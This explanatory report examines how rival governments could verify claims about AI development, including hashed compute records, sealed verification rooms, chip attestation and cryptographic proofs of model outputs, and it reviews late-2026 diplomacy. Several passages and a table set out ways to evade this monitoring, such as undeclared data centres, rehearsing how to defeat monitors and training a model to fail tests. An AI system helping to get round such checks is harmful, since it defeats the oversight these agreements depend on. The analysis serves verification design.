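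Sending reports to two bodies with different interests, such as a regulator and a legislative committee, would make it harder for either to suppress them, but it would also make leaks more likely. If each reader independently had a 2 percent chance of leaking a report, the chance of a leak would be about 4 percent with two readers and nearly 6 percent with three, which would be enough to keep the supervisor in the pump case from speaking up.

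## Proving claims about AI to rival states

Disclosure rules can help a company's own government and public judge it, but they would do little for a rival state, which has little reason to believe a confidential review by another country's companies. A statement from that country's regulator would not help much either. The United States and China might agree, for example, that neither would train an AI model above a certain size. If an American regulator then announced that American companies had complied, Chinese officials would be relying on the government whose promise was in doubt.

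*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* is Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It assumes that the government under inspection colludes with all its companies to break the rules in secret, and that the inspecting government colludes with its own companies to steal secrets during the checks. Most countries trust each other more than that, but a method that works under these assumptions should also work for them.

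Publishing everything would give the rival the model's weights, the training methods and a list of gaps in the safeguards, without proving that the record was complete. A government could publish honest records from nine data centres and never mention the tenth. The IAEA and ICAO can publish as much as they do partly because reactors and aviation laws are hard to hide, and because a rival gains little from reading about them.

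### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Arms-control inspectors have a similar problem. They need to confirm that the objects a country is dismantling are real nuclear warheads, but the host country will not let them see the warheads' design. One solution is an information barrier, an instrument that measures the object, hides the measurements and displays only pass or fail. Both sides then have to trust the instrument. The host worries that it secretly stores the measurements, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to pass everything.

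Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that information barriers make inspection systems much more complex and harder to authenticate, and may reduce confidence in future agreements. They propose a test that relies on such barriers as little as possible. It borrows the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, which convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

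The inspectors start with a reference warhead they accept as genuine and an item they want to test. The host sends neutrons through each object onto an array of detectors, which record them as bubbles. A warhead blocks more neutrons in some places than in others, and this pattern would reveal its design, so the host secretly preloads the detectors with the pattern's negative (Glaser 2015). A genuine warhead then brings every detector to the same total number of bubbles.

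In the simulations that total was 5,000, and the other figures in this example are invented. If a genuine warhead lets 1,200 neutrons through at one spot, the host preloads 3,800 bubbles there. The inspectors see 5,000 at every spot and learn nothing about the 1,200. A fake that lets 2,000 neutrons through at that spot would produce a total of 5,800.

The host could try to hide the fake by preloading only 3,000 bubbles at that spot. But the host has to prepare the arrays first, and the inspectors then choose at random which array goes behind which object. If the doctored array ends up behind the reference warhead, the total is 4,200 and the inspectors know something is wrong. A cheating host has a 50 percent chance of escaping detection in one round and about a 3 percent chance over five.

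Neutron counts vary by chance, by about 71 either way for a total of 5,000, so a difference of 800 would stand out but a difference of 50 at one spot would not. The host also has to add random variation to the preload, because otherwise the scatter in repeated tests would reveal how many neutrons had come through the warhead.

The same three researchers calculated in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) that the test could reliably detect a host who had removed material from a warhead. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated in the laboratory that two objects can be confirmed as identical without revealing their shape or composition. Its detectors contain no electronics, so neither side has to worry about hidden software. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), by researchers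 at MIT, describes an alternative that also protects the secret without electronics.

The test shows only that two objects match, so two identical fakes would pass. Inspectors could reduce this risk by picking the reference warhead themselves from a missile on active duty. The test also cannot detect warheads that the host has hidden elsewhere. Both weaknesses have close parallels in AI.

### Fingerprints of computer records

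The warhead test works because the host has to commit to something before the inspectors choose. This is easier with computer files. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. A company could give a rival government the hashes of its records, keep the records, and later open whichever ones the rival picked.

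Cankaya builds an inspection system on this principle. Simple devices called network taps copy the traffic between the machines in a data centre and calculate hashes of it, so the company cannot just invent its records afterwards. The inspecting government receives only the hashes and later selects some records at random, which the company loads into a sealed computing room. Computers there repeat the work, check that it matches the records, and release only an answer in a format that both sides agreed beforehand.

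Inspectors can detect false records by sampling, without checking every record. If a data centre produces a million records a month and 1,000 are false, an inspector who checks 3,000 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. If only one record is false, the chance is 0.3 percent. Sampling is therefore better at detecting large violations, such as a training run that takes weeks and leaves many records.

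The sealed room is an information barrier, and it raises the same question of who built the instrument. Cankaya proposes running the same calculation on computers from different suppliers and comparing the results, so that neither government has to trust the other's chips. Guards, cameras and occasional inspections would protect the equipment against tampering. A company would therefore have to accept foreign monitoring equipment, and probably some foreign inspectors, at its data centres.

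Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10 percent of the value of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. Installation should take weeks or months, using parts that are already available. Cankaya describes the design as a working draft, and these targets could easily prove optimistic.

Counting chips is an easier check, but a crude one. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, a cluster of 10,000 would need about 116 days at full speed to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold at which California's rules begin to apply. A cluster of 100,000 would need less than 12 days. Counting can therefore rule out a large training run at a small site, but at a big one inspectors also need to know what the chips were doing.

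*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how governments could locate AI chips, check that known chips are not running a large training job, and confirm that test results are authentic. It uses computing power as a stand-in for danger because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to base an agreement on it. Even with perfect inspection of computing power, a rival state would therefore know how big a model was but not how safe it was.

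A government could still cheat in several ways. The simplest is to use an undeclared data centre, much like hiding a warhead. It could also build a copy of the monitoring system and practise defeating it in private. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to catch would be using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign, because the computing would look normal.

A hash may also fail to match because of an honest error, such as faulty software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, rather than cheating. A government that treated every mismatch as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but it would deter nobody if it accepted every excuse. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, but leaves the details open.

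### Chips that vouch for their software

Some AI chips can sign a statement of which code they ran and protect the data from the computer's owner. This takes much less computation than repeating the work, and it could be enough for a customer or a friendly regulator. But anyone relying on the signature has to trust the company that made the chip.

Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that secure hardware moves trust to the manufacturer's keys and software and to the chip's resistance to physical snooping. The method also works only on particular chips, which do not include Google's or Amazon's own designs. A Chinese official who doubts American AI companies is unlikely to accept a signature from an American chipmaker. Cankaya doubts that governments would expect commercial suppliers to resist a foreign intelligence service, let alone their own government.

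### Proving which model gave an answer

Cryptographic proofs avoid this problem because the checker relies on mathematics instead of a manufacturer. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team released a prototype called FlashProve in November 2026, with collaborators including researchers at MIT and the Swiss university EPFL. The company first publishes a commitment to a model's weights. For each answer, it then produces a proof that a model with those weights gave that answer to that prompt. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

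Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and then covers roughly 16 million requests. On one high-end GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models), the system processes about 110 tokens, or word fragments, a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to verify.

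Progress has been quick. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that reported 150 seconds per token on one processor core, for a model with only 8 billion parameters. The hardware was far weaker, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement, but proofs for large models no longer look impossible.

Proofs still take a lot of computation. Producing one took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. A company that served its customers with 1,000 GPUs would need roughly another 72,000 to prove every answer. Proving a test score is more realistic. For a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each 1,024 tokens long, it would take one GPU about two and a half hours.

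Multiple-choice tests also suit FlashProve because, by default, each proof checks only one token of the answer. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, lists this and other gaps. FlashProve does not check the random choices that models usually make when writing, and it accepts a reply that somebody has cut short as a complete one. An optional setting checks every token, but by a looser standard. Many of the most worrying abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, show up only in tasks too long for 1,024 tokens.

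FlashProve also proves the behaviour of a simplified model that uses whole-number arithmetic. Its top choice of token differed from the ordinary model's about 7 percent of the time on one set of texts and 9 percent on another. A company would have to serve customers the simplified model to prove what they receive. Otherwise an honest company would sometimes be unable to produce a proof, and a rival state might mistake this for cheating.

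Solberg built Sable, a competing system, and so has an interest in finding fault. Sable covers whole replies, including the random choices, and takes 41 to 50 times as long as the ordinary calculation. But its proofs reveal some information about the model, and after about 20,000 of them a checker could work out the weights. That rules it out for a company that wants to keep a model secret from a foreign government.

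Song's system, FlashProve-Next, lets a company run its model as usual and checks only a random sample of the work. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10 percent would make the proof roughly 6.6 times as expensive. The default may be acceptable to customers who suspect a provider of swapping in a cheaper model, but a treaty inspector would probably want the stricter setting.

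Software errors could undermine any of these systems. Anthropic used a proof-checking program to verify FlashProve's protocol, but Pogorelec reports that the team will not promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the working code match. The part that produces the proofs has not been verified in this way. A mistake there should not make a false claim pass a sound checker, but it could leak the secrets the proof is meant to hide.

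All these proofs cover only the answers that someone asks about. A company could prove that its approved model answered all the inspectors' questions while running a far more dangerous model elsewhere. To rule that out, inspectors would also need to monitor the chips.

### What mathematics can prove and what people have to say

The table sorts claims a rival state might want to check. The first four depend on records or calculations, and the last three depend on people being frank.

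| Claim | Possible evidence | Position in late 2026 | How to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No declared data centre ran a training job above the agreed size | Network taps, hashes and sampled checks | Designs | Use an undeclared data centre |
| A chip ran a particular program | A statement signed by the chip | Available to those who trust the manufacturer | Compromise the manufacturer |
| A particular model gave an answer | Cryptographic proof | Prototype, at about 72 times the normal cost | Run another model elsewhere |
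| A model got a particular test score | Proofs of its answers to randomly chosen questions | Feasible for short multiple-choice tests | Train the model to do badly on that kind of test |
| Staff can raise concerns safely | Confidential interviews | Routine in nuclear reviews | Intimidate or coach staff |
| Managers have not ignored warnings | Interviews and internal messages | Depends on access that companies grant | Keep warnings out of writing |
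| The company is not hiding known weaknesses | Interviews | Depends on staff speaking up | Say nothing |

A proven test score can still mislead. The proof shows that the model gave certain answers, but not that the test measures anything dangerous or that the company did not train the model to fail it. An engineer who knew about such training could disclose it in one conversation, but calculations on the answers might not detect it.

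The two kinds of evidence might be combined in the case of the invented company whose monitoring missed 300 of 1,000 rule-breaking actions. The company could commit to its monitoring system, let the rival's inspectors draw test actions at random from an agreed pool, and prove only how many the system caught. The rival would learn that the system caught 70 percent, which is more than it could learn from a human reviewer's signed verdict, but it would not learn which actions the system missed.

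But the proof would not show that the team had switched off some checks to save money, or how long managers had known. Domestic reviewers learned this from an engineer, who would be much less likely to mention it if the account were going to a hostile government. The loss in the candour model would then include the danger of looking like a traitor, which keeping the account out of the newspapers would do little to reduce.

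Giving inspectors hashes of every record and letting them open a random sample works much less well for staff reports than for computer records. Suppose a company has 200 incident reports and has toned down two of them before handing over the hashes. Inspectors would have to read about 155 reports to have a 95 percent chance of opening at least one of the two. Each person who wrote a report would then face a 78 percent chance of a foreign inspector reading it, and the supervisor in the pump case would stay silent if that chance were above 5 percent.

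Hashes can still help a domestic regulator check human evidence, such as a company's internal warnings. If the company regularly gave the regulator hashes of these warnings, it could not rewrite them undetected after an accident. The hashes would not show that the warnings were complete, since managers can ask staff to report problems by phone instead of in writing.

The most promising combination is for people to tell inspectors where to look and for inspectors to check those tips against technical evidence. In the earlier example, an inspector who checked 3,000 of a million records had a 0.3 percent chance of finding the only false one. An employee's tip could lead the inspector straight to it. The inspector would not have to trust the employee, because if the tip were false, the record would pass the check. A tip about an undeclared data centre would be even more useful, because sampling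 the declared ones would never find it.

Relying on whistleblowers works only if someone is willing to come forward. An employee who reports a violation to a foreign government may face prison, and no company confidentiality rule can reduce that risk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) outlines options for protecting whistleblowers from state suppression. If a government were colluding with its companies, protection would have to come from abroad, perhaps through asylum and a secure way to make contact.

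Rival states can also talk about safety without proving anything. WANO's members include operators in countries that are military rivals. AI companies could not simply copy WANO's visits, because visitors would learn valuable secrets, but they could discuss incidents that reveal nothing about training. Cankaya's five sample treaty rules include a regular summit on safety research, the only rule Cankaya does not suggest verifying.

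### The diplomacy of late 2026

On 9 November 2026 governments and companies signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which names verification as one of the areas where results are urgent. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. Signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and policymakers promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

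The Paris Call covers both provable claims and claims that depend on candour, but it includes no method for checking either. Companies will presumably decide which findings are sensitive. A standard format would make published results easier to compare, though a sceptical government would still have to take them on trust. The declaration sets no deadlines, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

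Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies among the signatories of the Paris Call. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies, including France, Japan, the United Kingdom, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Neither the United States nor China is on the list, so the Paris Call does not bind the two governments that would most need to verify each other's claims.

Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The UN has an advantage over the Paris Call because it includes both the United States and China. But an oversight body would face the same mistrust when it asked to read a company's files, because each government would suspect the other's inspectors of spying.

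The Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said in a written answer on 3 December that Britain's AI Security Institute would publish details of new international technical standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The prime minister has called for agreement on four "guardrails", which the answer does not list, and has promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain holds the G20 presidency. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take the standards to the G20 in 2027.

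A standard for hashing training records would be a good first step. Governments that do not trust each other could accept a UN body that held only the hashes, because a spy who stole them would learn almost nothing. A hash made in 2027 could help settle a dispute in 2030, but a company that began hashing after the dispute started could have altered its records first. The hashes would prove only that the records had not changed since the company submitted the hashes, so inspectors would still need network taps or something similar to show that the records were accurate when hashed.
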